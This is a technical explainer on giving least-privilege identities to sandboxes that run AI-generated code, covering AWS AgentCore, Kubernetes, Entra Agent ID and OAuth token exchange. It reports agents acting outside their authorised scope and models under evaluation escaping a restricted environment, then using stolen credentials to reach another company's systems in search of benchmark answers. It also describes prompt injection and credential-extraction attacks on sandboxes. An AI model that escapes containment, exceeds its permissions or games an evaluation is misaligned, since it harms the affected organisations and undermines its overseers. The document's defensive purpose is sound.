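# Least-privilege identities for sandboxes that run untrusted AI-generated code

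## What a sandbox's identity is, and why isolating the code is not enough

A sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from the machine that hosts it and from the other programs on that machine. Some sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and processes but share the host's operating-system kernel. Others are microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernel. Companies whose products let a language model write and run code put that code in a sandbox because it is untrusted, meaning that nobody has vetted it or the packages it installs.

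A sandbox controls what untrusted code can touch on its own machine, including files, memory and other processes. It does not control how services outside it, such as a database or a storage service, respond to the code's requests. That depends on the sandbox's identity, which is the account or role that the code makes requests under and that holds its permissions. If that identity has permission to read a company's customer records, the code may still download them even when it cannot open a single file on its host.

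In a case from September 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a way to run commands inside a code sandbox of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the researchers read the temporary credentials of the sandbox's role even though the microVM isolation held throughout.

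### One request, from the generated code to the storage service

A hypothetical reporting service has 40 customers, each with 500 sales files in the service's cloud storage, for a total of 20,000 files. When an employee of one customer asks a question about one file, a language model writes a short Python program that analyses the file and saves a chart. The program runs in a sandbox. A trusted program, the harness, calls the model, starts the sandbox and controls what the sandbox receives. The generated code needs to read one file and write one chart.

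If the service runs on AWS, the reading of that file goes as follows.

1. The Python program names the file and the action, "read". The storage library it uses then looks for a credential: a key, token or certificate that proves an identity to a service. It finds one at the metadata service, a local network address that supplies temporary credentials for the sandbox's role. A role is an identity that belongs to no one person; a program takes it on for a time. The role that a sandbox takes on is its execution role.
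2. The request reaches AWS, which matches the credential to an identity that the account trusts. AWS's *How IAM works*, the introduction to the platform's Identity and Access Management system, uses the word "principal" for the person or application behind a request.
3. AWS gathers what it knows about the request: the action, the resource, the principal, data about the resource such as its tags, and circumstances such as the time and the network address. It compares these with the policies that apply. A permission is the right to perform one action on one resource or set of resources, and a policy is the set of written rules that allow or deny an identity's actions. AWS refuses every request by default. Some rule has to allow each part of the request, and a rule that explicitly denies it overrides any rule that allows it.
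4. The storage service returns the file, or an error.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the same order (authentication, context, evaluation) but notes that a few services, including storage, accept some requests from anonymous users.

The items in the third step do not include the author of the code, the question that led the model to write it or, unless the operator has arranged for it, the customer who asked the question. A correct program and a hijacked one produce the same request if both use the same role's credential and name the same file. In this sequence, only the role's policy can limit the response to the files the job needs. If the policy allows reading everything in the storage area, the service will return any of the 20,000 files to either program.

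In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and concluded that it is therefore also "the unit of accountability". If the sandboxes of all 40 customers run under one role, the storage service treats that role, rather than any individual customer, as the accountable party.

### Ambient authority

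The Python program in the example named a file, and the library supplied a credential that the program never chose. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this "ambient authority": authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its technical example is the Unix file system, where a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on whose program it is. Coding agents on a developer's own computer also have ambient authority, because they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user (NVIDIA, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*). *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for the credentials and permissions that an execution environment automatically makes available to AI agents in general.

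Miller and colleagues defend an alternative, the capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource and carries the right to use it. A program that holds a capability for one sales file can use that file but cannot even form a request for another. They argue in part that access lists are too coarse. Administrators have to name each party on a list, so they keep the parties few and stable, typically user accounts, instead of listing each running copy of a program. Every copy then has the whole account's authority. Cloud administrators have a similar incentive to use one role for all sandboxes, since creating one for each run is more work. Ambient authority also creates the conditions for a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its caller and can be led to use it on the caller's behalf.

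Two large providers say that code in their sandboxes can access the credentials there. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers the company's hosted sandboxes for agents, warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". This is true in every network mode, so the code can still access the credentials of the sandbox's role when an operator cuts the sandbox off from the public internet. AWS advises least privilege for the role, especially with language models, because they can generate arbitrary code.

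OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also warns that agent-generated code can read a different credential, the "environment key", which a program called the executor needs to connect the customer's environment to OpenAI. The key only permits connecting environments, so a thief could do little with it. The application key, which can start sessions and run the model, belongs outside the environment. Storing a secret in a secrets manager does not help if the operator then injects it into the environment, where the code can read it. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests.

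The warnings are good evidence because neither provider has a commercial reason to exaggerate this exposure. AWS leaves the operator more work than OpenAI does. OpenAI set the environment key's narrow scope itself, while the scope of an AWS execution role depends on the customer's policy.

### Least privilege

The principle behind this advice comes from the same 1975 paper. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the relevant page in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university computer security course. Under the principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder gave its main purpose as limiting the damage from "an accident or error", so it applies even without an attacker. They added that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, so there are fewer opportunities for improper use, and that it leaves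 fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

Another principle on that page, fail-safe defaults, explains why AWS denies access by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access explicitly tends to block access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that lists what to exclude tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Mistakes in a role's policy work in much the same way. If the reporting service's role lacks a permission it needs, charts stop appearing and somebody complains, but if it has a permission it doesn't need, the charts still appear and nobody has a reason to check the policy.

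Limiting access to what is "necessary to complete the job" requires someone to know what the job is. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a phone app with an agent. An app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task can change. An agent told to comment on one issue in a code repository needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If it is then asked to summarise the issue, it needs different access, and by then its context may contain untrusted text. The right policy is therefore "only known once the task is specified".

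In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) accept that static, hand-written policies fall behind in such conditions, but still argue for keeping the 1975 principles. Their design gives each task a temporary agent that receives only the data for that task and ends when the task does. The problem is milder for the reporting service than for a general assistant, because the job always has the same structure even though the question varies, and the harness can identify the customer and the file before the model writes any code.

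### Four ways the code can go wrong

An outsider may have steered the model through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow the outsider's instructions. NVIDIA ranks the indirect kind, where the text arrives in material the model reads while working, as the primary threat to coding agents. In the reporting service, the text could be in a product name or comment field in the sales file. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a test of a very similar system, an internal analytics tool in which a third-party library used a model to turn questions into Python and then ran the code. The library filtered the code for dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's testers still steered the model into writing code that ran commands of their choosing on the system. NVIDIA concluded that filtering is a useful extra layer, but that all model-written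 code must be treated as untrusted.

Hostile code may also come from third parties. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists third-party scripts that agents fetch at run time and plugins of unknown origin as sources of untrusted code, along with the model's own commands. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, that could let a compromised third-party add-on expose a developer's keys without escaping the sandbox. Docker released a patch on November 30, 2026.

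Generated code can also do damage by mistake. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks built on real past vulnerabilities, in which the best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how often a short Python script for a sales chart goes wrong, and newer models may do better. But even rare errors are a problem for the reporting service. If the role permits overwriting the sales file, a program that saves its chart under that file's name destroys the file.

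Finally, the code may pursue the right goal by means nobody intended. Rashidi describes an experiment that measured, over about 7,500 runs, how often coding agents took steps outside their task. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the experimenters removed the sentence that stated the authorised scope. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was more severe. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, relayed in IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026), models being evaluated for cyber capability escaped a restricted environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of benchmark answers. Nicolas Blank, a consultant quoted by IT-Online, argues that the models' capability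 affected how they pursued the goal while "identity and access controls determined where they could go". He is right about the credentials, but a narrower role would not have closed the software flaws.

A sound design accounts for all four, because the storage service cannot distinguish them and a missing permission blocks the forbidden request in every case. A missing permission does not block requests that the policy allows, however, and Rashidi notes that the unrequested actions in the experiment were all within the agents' permissions.

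*Sandman* (2026), a production sandbox service that runs model-written code during model training, applies this assumption. It treats the training program, the graders and the cluster's control plane as trusted, and the models' code as untrusted. The code runs with full administrator rights in containers that share a kernel with other workloads, which is the weaker kind of isolation. The service that starts the sandboxes also has a narrow identity. It can create and delete containers in its own area of the cluster, but cannot create network policies.

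### How little research concerns identity

Rashidi's July 2026 survey of execution security for coding agents sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories. Two papers fall under "identity and credential delegation", compared with five on isolation architectures and six on escapes and adversarial tests. The count probably understates the existing work, because each paper could enter only one category and the listed search terms include "sandbox", "capability" and "access control" but neither "identity" nor "credential". The two papers also address a different problem from the reporting service's. One extends the login standards OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect so that a person can delegate limited rights to an agent, and the other uses cryptography to verify chains of delegation between agents. By Rashidi's description, neither is about the role that a cloud platform gives to a sandbox.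 Operators depend largely on providers' documentation and incident reports for information about that role.

*Aletheia* (September 2026) comes closer. It tests whether a task needs the permissions that a code repository's rules request for a coding agent. It runs the task once in a sandbox with all the permissions and again in sandboxes that each lack one, then compares the results. If the agent completes the task without a permission, the request for it was excessive. The method addresses repository rules, not cloud roles, but an operator of the reporting service could test an execution role the same way, by removing one permission, requesting a chart, and checking whether it still appears.

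## Giving each sandbox its own identity, or none at all

Before writing a policy for a sandbox's role, an operator should ask whether the sandbox needs a role. Much generated code only turns supplied files into other files, and that work requires no account with any outside service. The reporting service is an example. Instead of letting the Python program request the sales file from storage, the harness can handle both ends of the job:

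1. The harness identifies the customer from the employee's login, checks that the chosen file belongs to that customer, and downloads it under its own identity.
2. It starts a sandbox that has no role and copies the file in.
3. The generated program reads the local copy and writes a chart to a local folder.
4. The harness takes the chart out, saves it to storage under a name of its own choosing, and deletes the sandbox.

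A hijacked program can now read one sales file instead of 20,000, and it cannot destroy the original because it has only a copy. It can still draw a misleading chart and, if the sandbox has internet access, send the file to an outsider. The harness can read every customer's files, so it would be a confused deputy if it fetched whatever file the generated code requested. It should therefore take no file names or destinations from the sandbox, and should check that the "chart" is an image of a plausible size before saving it.

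The arrangement works less well when the program has to search a large database to find which records it needs. The sandbox then needs either an identity or a credential broker.

### Creating an AWS sandbox without a role

AgentCore, AWS's platform for hosting agents, runs generated code in Code Interpreter and hosts the agent itself in Runtime. AWS's reference pages list the execution role as optional for Code Interpreter (*CreateCodeInterpreter*) but required for Runtime (*CreateAgentRuntime*). An operator who runs generated code inside Runtime, next to the agent, therefore cannot choose to have no identity.

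BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends giving Code Interpreter no role when the code doesn't need to call AWS, because the microVM then has no credentials to leak. AWS also supplies a ready-made interpreter with the most restrictive options, according to AWS's *Resource management*. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* reports that this interpreter includes AWS's command-line tool but no credentials for it.

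Deployment tools can affect whether an interpreter gets a role. AWS's *CodeInterpreterCustom* documents an experimental module of the AWS Cloud Development Kit, a tool for defining infrastructure in a programming language. If the developer names no role, the kit creates one. It also defaults to a network mode with public internet access. The documentation for Pulumi, a similar tool, lists the role as required in the interpreter's "sandbox" network mode, but AWS's own reference page does not include this requirement. An operator who wants no role should therefore inspect the interpreter after deployment. Even a role with few permissions puts a credential within the code's reach, and the code gains any permission later added to the role.

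### What other platforms attach by default

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster of machines, groups containers into units called Pods and calls a program's identity a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, if nobody chooses an account for a Pod, Kubernetes assigns the one named "default" in that part of the cluster and places its credential in the Pod. On a cluster with role-based access control, this account can at first do little more than discover what operations the cluster offers. The danger is that an administrator may later give it a permission for one program, and every other Pod using the account will receive that permission too. Deleting the account does not help, because Kubernetes replaces it.

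The remedy is to set `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on either the service account or the Pod. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the Pod's setting takes precedence if the two differ. An administrator who changes only the account therefore relies on whoever writes the Pod's configuration not to override it.

Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes extension for isolated workloads, sets `automountServiceAccountToken` to false by default, but only for sandboxes it creates from a template. Sandboxes defined directly keep the Kubernetes default. For the version on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* marks the setting as required in its sample template. The setting keeps the Kubernetes credential out of the Pod, and that version's default network policy blocks the metadata server, which supplies credentials for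 Google's cloud services.

To let a GKE sandbox use cloud storage, an operator has to grant the permission to the Pod's service account and also open the network policy to the metadata server, so a mistaken grant alone doesn't give the code access. This protection is lost if the operator switches Agent Sandbox to its "Unmanaged" network setting without putting another policy in place.

Google's Cloud Run, which runs containers without requiring the operator to manage servers, has offered sandboxes in public preview since July 2026. Each sandbox starts inside one of the operator's running containers, but code in the sandbox cannot read the container's environment variables or call the metadata server (Pei and Block, 2026, *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*). The sandbox also has no outbound network access unless the operator enables it.

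These are the strictest defaults of the platforms described here, but they leave a gap in the file system. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* notes that code in the sandbox can, by default, read the files of the container around it. The generated code can therefore read any key that a developer left in the container image, which makes OpenAI's advice never to embed keys in images especially important here. If the harness downloads files for two customers into one container, a program working for the first can also read the second's files without any credential. The reporting service would have to serve one customer at a time in each container and delete the files between customers.

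### What it costs to borrow an identity

When the code does need to call a service, the quickest solution is usually to reuse an existing identity. The table shows four such shortcuts for the reporting service. The neighbouring service in the table is a hypothetical billing job that reads and changes invoices.

| Borrowed identity | What generated code can do | What else stops when the operator revokes it | Whom the logs name |
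|---|---|---|---|
| Default account | Anything an administrator has allowed that account | Every other program that relies on it | An account that many programs use |
| Developer's login | Anything the developer can do, on any product | The developer's own work | The developer |
| Harness | Read all 20,000 files, start sandboxes, call the model | The whole reporting service | The harness, for its own requests and the code's |
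| Billing job | Read and change invoices | Billing | The billing job |

Operators most easily overlook how shared identities complicate revocation. During an incident, somebody has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious sandbox, and that decision takes longer if cutting it off also stops billing. In security advice from July 2026, Microsoft warns that secrets shared among agents make revocation "slow and incomplete" and erase accountability. It recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose, in place of a shared secret or a reused service account. Microsoft sells identity management, so it has an interest in customers creating more identities, but its warning is sound because programs that share an identity look the same in a service's logs, as all 40 customers do under a single role.

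A developer's login is a special problem because its permissions follow a person's job. They grow when the developer takes on new work, and the product may break when the developer leaves. The login often gets in during testing. Google's Python client for Agent Sandbox, for example, uses the developer's own credentials to manage sandboxes, and Google Cloud tells operators to give the controlling application an identity of its own in production. (Delegation, in which a program acts for a signed-in user with part of that user's rights, is a different arrangement.)

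The harness's identity is the most harmful one to share, because the harness controls what every sandbox receives. Code that can make requests as the harness can start a new sandbox with more access than the one it runs in.

### OpenAI's environment key

Some sandboxes need a credential just to take part in the system. OpenAI's executor, for example, has to connect to OpenAI before it can receive any work, so its sandbox must hold a credential. OpenAI gives the sandbox an environment key and leaves the broader application key with the harness.

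The environment key can only connect environments, but someone who copies it might connect a machine of their own. The harm would depend on whether the application then sends work to that machine. Operators should revoke a key that they suspect has leaked.

The key's narrow scope also doesn't separate users inside one environment. If two customers' programs run in the same environment, each may find the other's files there. OpenAI advises using separate environments for users who must not share data, and a dedicated project for each application.

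### One identity per product, customer, session or task

A dedicated identity can still grant too much access. Suppose employees of the 40 customers hold 200 conversations a day with the reporting service, and each conversation contains three questions, each about a different file. A session is one conversation, and a task is one question and the program that answers it. If the code reads storage directly, the operator has four main options.

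| One identity for each | Number of identities | Files a hijacked program can read | What the identity in the log reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 20,000 | The reporting service |
| Customer | 40 | 500 | The customer |
| Session | 200 new ones a day | 3 to 500 | The conversation |
| Task | 600 new ones a day | 1 | The question |

Moving from one identity to 40, one per customer, brings the largest gain for the least work. It cuts the exposed files by 97.5%, and the list of identities changes only when a customer joins or leaves. It also puts a boundary between different companies' data, where a leak would do the most damage.

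A session identity limits access less than it seems to, because the harness has no way to determine at the start of the conversation which files the employee will ask about. It must either allow all 500 at once or change permissions during the session to add each file as the employee selects it. The clearer benefits are that the identity is short-lived and that its log entries belong to one conversation.

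Giving each task its own identity provides the best isolation, but the harness has to create 600 identities a day, attach a policy to each one and then delete it. If 1% of the deletions fail, more than 2,000 abandoned identities accumulate in a year.

Startup speed also matters. Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of running sandboxes ready, and GKE can then hand one over in less than a second. But Kubernetes does not allow changes to an existing Pod's service account, so the identity is fixed before a customer arrives. With one account per customer, the reporting service would need 40 pools. At two waiting sandboxes per pool, as in Google's sample configuration, that makes 80 idle sandboxes instead of two. An identity for each session or task would rule out a shared pool. Sandboxes without an identity avoid this problem because the harness can take any of them from one pool and then copy in the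 right file.

Microsoft favors stable identities. In July 2026 it advised usually putting time limits on entitlements, meaning activated roles, tokens or approvals, "rather than trying to create a new identity for every task". The identity remains so that it can have an owner, regular credential changes and an orderly retirement, while extra privileges last only as long as a particular workflow.

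The opposite argument is that an identity nobody removes can regain its old access. Microsoft itself notes in its security recommendations for AI that a disabled agent identity keeps its role assignments, group memberships and other grants. If an administrator re-enables the identity by mistake, or an attacker does so on purpose, all of these grants take effect again without a new approval. If the harness instead deletes the identity at the end of a session, no such grants remain. Zhang and colleagues follow the same reasoning in their design, which uses a temporary agent for each task.

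Microsoft is writing mainly about agents that work for months across email, files and ticketing systems. Such an agent resembles the harness, for which a stable identity makes sense. A sandbox that draws one chart exists for seconds, and its access should end when it does. That does not necessarily require a new account, since a permanent account can have temporary credentials. In Kubernetes, for example, the standard token names the individual Pod as well as the service account, and Kubernetes revokes the token about a minute after the Pod's scheduled deletion. However, an outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting it until that date, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

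For the reporting service, no identity is still the best choice. If the code had to read storage directly, 40 stable customer identities would work well, provided the platform can issue each run a credential that covers one file and expires soon after the run. This would limit access about as tightly as task identities do, without creating 600 new accounts a day.

### Parent and child identities in Entra Agent ID

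Managing 40 similar identities is easier with a template. Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity platform, provides one called a "blueprint". The security company Compass Security tested the system for about two weeks in 2026 and describes three main objects. The blueprint holds the credentials and general settings. A "blueprint principal" represents the blueprint inside one organisation's directory and manages the identities below it. Each child identity is an account that an agent uses, with its own permissions.

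A child cannot log in by itself. The blueprint first authenticates with its own credential and obtains an exchange token for one child. The child then presents this token to get an access token for the service it will use. Because every login depends on the blueprint's credential, Compass concludes that compromising that credential may affect all the children.

In the reporting service, each customer could have a child identity with access to that customer's 500 files. A hijacked program that finds one child's access token can read those 500 files, but one that finds the blueprint's credential can obtain tokens for all 40 children and read all 20,000. The harness, or a separate service that only issues tokens, should therefore hold the blueprint's credential, and the sandbox should receive at most the final access token. Splitting the customers among four blueprints would limit the exposure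 from one stolen credential to 5,000 files, but there would be four credentials to protect.

Who controls the blueprint matters as much as who holds its credential. In Compass's tests, the blueprint's owners and holders of two administrator roles could add new credentials to it. The blueprint principal could also create new child identities at any time, so deleting a misused child does not shut out someone who has the blueprint's credential. The operator also has to replace the credential.

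In Entra, a new child inherits a permission if its blueprint allows that permission to be inherited and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. Inheritance saves work when all agents need the same access, but the reporting service's children each need different files, so they should inherit nothing. Microsoft blocks some dangerous permissions for agent identities, but not enough to replace a careful policy. When Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions, the system refused 97 and accepted the rest, including six that the company classes as dangerous.

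Inheritance also makes child identities harder to check. Compass found that inherited permissions do not appear on the child identity itself, so an administrator who looks only there may see an empty list for an agent that can read the whole directory. To find out what a child can do, the administrator also has to examine the blueprint and its principal.

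## Who may run code under the sandbox's identity

After choosing an identity for a sandbox, an operator has to decide who may run code under it. A role that can read one customer's 500 sales files does no harm if only that customer's authorised employees can cause code to run, but it exposes the files if another customer's employees can too. The caller is the person or program that causes the code to run.

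### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The compiler also let users specify a file for debugging output. One user specified the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's licence rather than the user's rights, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

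The compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The debugging code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

Hardy explains that checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. Tymshare added a way for programs to select one of their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. A user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

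### Running code amounts to using the role

Permission to run code in a sandbox amounts to permission to use its role. The caller can control the whole program, whereas Hardy's user controlled only a file name, and the program can make any request that the role allows. Checks inside the sandbox are little help because the caller's code runs there too.

In a 2025 demonstration with AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, Sonrai Security concluded that anyone who can run code in a custom interpreter can in effect take on its execution role. AWS built the tool for agents, but people and ordinary programs with the right permission can also call it directly. An employee with no access to customer files could therefore read them by submitting a program to an interpreter that has access.

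In *Sandboxed to Compromised*, a follow-up study, Sonrai Security researchers took a role's credentials out of an interpreter without internet access and used them elsewhere. A caller could then use permissions that the network setting had made unusable inside the interpreter.

In 2026, BeyondTrust found the same exposure in four AgentCore products: Code Interpreter, Runtime, a hosted browser, and a ready-made agent program that AWS calls Harness. For Runtime and Harness, the single permission `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` was enough, because it lets a caller run commands with full administrator rights inside the agent's microVM. The commands bypass the model, so its instructions and safety filters don't affect them.

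AWS introduced the permission in March 2026 so that customers could run routine jobs such as tests and builds without involving the model, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The danger is that people may hold it without knowing. BeyondTrust notes that AWS's ready-made policy `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess` includes it, and AWS acknowledges in *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* that this policy "grants broad permissions". A developer given the policy to deploy agents may also be able to act under the roles of agents already running.

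### Using an existing sandbox or creating one

BeyondTrust distinguishes between callers who use an existing resource and callers who create a new one. For Code Interpreter, the difference is as follows.

| | Run code in an existing interpreter | Create an interpreter with a chosen role |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions needed | `StartCodeInterpreterSession` and `InvokeCodeInterpreter` | `iam:PassRole` and `CreateCodeInterpreter`, plus the two for running code |
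| Role the caller can use | The one the interpreter already has | Any role that the caller may pass and AgentCore may take on |
| What to review | Who can run code in each interpreter | Who can pass which roles |

`iam:PassRole` is the permission to pass a role to an AWS service. Each role also has a trust policy that specifies who may assume the role, and the new interpreter can use it only if that policy allows AgentCore to do so.

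Suppose the reporting service's AWS account has a narrow role for drawing charts and a broad role for nightly backups, and AgentCore can assume either. A developer who may pass any role can create an interpreter with the backup role and read all 20,000 files. To prevent this, the operator has to limit the developer's `iam:PassRole` to the chart role or stop the backup role from trusting AgentCore. Narrowing the chart role would not help. BeyondTrust attributes most accidental escalation paths to overly broad `iam:PassRole` grants, but gives no count.

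The two rights also belong to different parties. The harness doesn't need to choose roles to run code, and a deployment system can create interpreters without the right to run customers' programs in them. AWS's getting-started policy for Code Interpreter grants creating, starting and invoking interpreters in one statement. This is convenient for a developer trying out the product, but an operator should separate the two rights before customers use it. With AWS's Cloud Development Kit, the operator can grant one identity the right to invoke one named interpreter.

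### AWS's rule for callers

AWS advises that an execution role should have "equal or fewer privileges than the users who can invoke it". If the operator follows this rule, callers gain no permissions they did not already have.

When several people share a sandbox, its role must stay within the permissions they all have. If a sales manager may read all 500 of a customer's files and a trainee only 20 of them, a role for both can cover at most those 20. The operator can also break this rule without changing the role, by admitting a caller with fewer permissions. Someone who reviews only the role's policy will miss this.

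The rule's effect also depends on whom the operator counts as a caller. In the reporting service, only the harness calls the interpreter directly, but it does so to answer questions from customers' employees, so those employees are callers too. If the operator counted only the harness, even a role with access to all 20,000 files would comply with the rule, because the harness can read every file.

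When Sonrai reported its second finding, AWS replied that the code's access to the role's credentials was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for configuring roles properly. AWS then published the page containing this rule. AWS's position is consistent, since the product delivers credentials so that code can use the role. But customers can follow the rule only if they can identify the callers, and AWS made that harder than necessary.

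### Policies on individual resources

For this reason, Sonrai asked AWS for resource-based policies, which an operator attaches to a resource such as an interpreter to specify who may use it. Without them, an operator has to check every identity's policy in the account to find out who can run code in one interpreter.

AWS has since met part of the request. Kamino (2025), in *I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support*, reported in December that Runtime had such policies, and AWS added them to Memory, which stores information for agents, in March 2026. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists Runtime, Memory and Gateway, which connects agents to tools. It does not list Code Interpreter or the browser, and AWS's release notes from December 2025 to June 2026 do not announce support for either. So as of mid-2026, Code Interpreter, the AgentCore tool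 for running generated code, still lacked the control Sonrai had requested. Its operators have to rely on each caller's policy and on organisation-wide deny rules.

A resource-based policy for Runtime can restrict who calls `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, but listing the approved callers may not shut out everyone else. According to AWS's general table, a caller whose own policy allows an action can perform it even if the resource's policy doesn't mention that caller. But elsewhere on the same page, AWS says that any existing Runtime policy must allow the action. An operator can avoid the ambiguity by explicitly denying everyone except the approved callers.

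### The intersection of caller and sandbox

AWS's rule works poorly for an agent whose callers have very different permissions. Suppose a reader, an operator and an administrator at the company behind the reporting service share an agent that helps keep the service running. ("Operator" is a job here, so the business running the sandbox is "the company" from now on.) The sandbox's role can read logs, restart the service and undo a software release.

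Under AWS's rule, the role could keep only the permission to read logs, because that is the only permission the reader has. The agent then could not restart the service for the operator. If the company instead gives every caller the full role, the reader can have the agent undo a release.

The alternative is to calculate the code's permissions separately for each request. The code then gets only the permissions that both the caller and the sandbox have.

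| Caller | Caller's own permissions | What code run for this caller may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read logs | Read logs |
| Operator | Read logs, restart the service | Read logs, restart the service |
| Administrator | Read logs, restart the service, undo a release, delete customer files | Read logs, restart the service, undo a release |

The administrator can delete customer files in person but not through the agent, because the sandbox's role lacks that permission.

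If *C* is the set of the caller's permissions and *S* the set of the sandbox's, the effective authority *E* has to lie within both. It must lie within *C* so that nobody gains permissions by using the agent, and within *S* because the company has approved only those permissions for generated code. The largest set that meets both conditions is

*E* = *C* ∩ *S*

If the sandbox then passes work to a second agent with permissions *T*, the resulting permissions are *C* ∩ *S* ∩ *T*, which is never larger than *C* ∩ *S*. Microsoft has a similar principle for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in production systems: the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it.

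Some programs legitimately need more authority than their callers. Hardy's compiler had to write statistics to a file that its users were not supposed to change, and a strict intersection would have blocked it. The reporting service has a similar need if each run must add a line to a usage record that customers cannot edit. The harness should write that line, because it is a trusted program with a fixed task, and the sandbox then needs no extra permission. Sonrai similarly advises that, when access to AWS is predictable, a developer can put the permitted operations in a separate function and let the agent call it.

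Some work also has no human caller. An incident or a schedule can start Azure SRE Agent when nobody is present, so the company has to decide whose authority replaces *C*. Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve changes, and blocks deletions.

The intersection does not stop prompt injection either. If hostile text in a log steers the model during the administrator's session, the generated code can still restart the service or undo a release. In the reader's session, the same text can only make the code read more logs, so administrators have good reason to use the agent with a reader's permissions for routine questions.

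### Carrying both identities in one token

A service needs the identities of both the caller and the sandbox to apply the intersection rule. An ordinary request made under an execution role may identify only the role. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that at re:Invent 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. An agent's identity is still only one of the two that the service needs.

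*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to carry both. OAuth is a widely used system in which an authorization server issues tokens that give programs limited access. If the operator asks the agent to restart the service, the exchange can go as follows.

1. The operator signs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies the operator. This is the subject token. It may contain a "may_act" entry that names who is allowed to act for the operator.
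2. The harness sends the subject token to the authorization server, together with an actor token that identifies the sandbox. It also names the service it wants to reach and the scope, or range of access, it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy. If it approves, it issues a new token with the operator as the subject and the sandbox in an "act" entry.
4. The receiving service reads both identities and decides whether to allow the restart.

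The standard calls this delegation. In impersonation, by contrast, the new token identifies only the operator, so the service can't tell the sandbox from the operator and can't apply the sandbox's own limits. A harness that sends no actor token can get only impersonation. Even if it sends one, the server may still issue a token that identifies only the operator, so the company should check the tokens it receives.

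The standard does not define how the two sets of permissions combine. If a service checks only the subject, the sandbox can do anything the operator is allowed to do within the token's scope, while checking only the actor recreates the confused deputy problem. To apply the intersection rule, either the authorization server has to limit the token's scope to the shared permissions or the receiving service has to check both identities.

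When one agent passes work to another, a token can list the earlier actors, but the standard forbids services from using them in access decisions. The issuer must therefore include any limits from earlier agents in the new token's scope when issuing it.

Cancelling the operator's original token also does not necessarily cancel the new one. In the standard's delegation example, the new token lasts an hour, so if the company withdraws the operator's access one minute after such an exchange, the sandbox's token could remain valid for another 59 minutes.

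AWS added this kind of exchange to AgentCore's identity service in April 2026. That same month, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a further standard, arguing that existing specifications still give no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. A company that connects products from several suppliers should therefore test whether each one reads both the user's identity and the agent's.

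### Caller roles in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent has four caller roles, which Microsoft applies before the model starts reasoning about a request. Readers can observe the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but cannot change shared behaviour. Operators can manage shared settings but cannot approve highly privileged actions. Only administrators can approve or delegate those actions.

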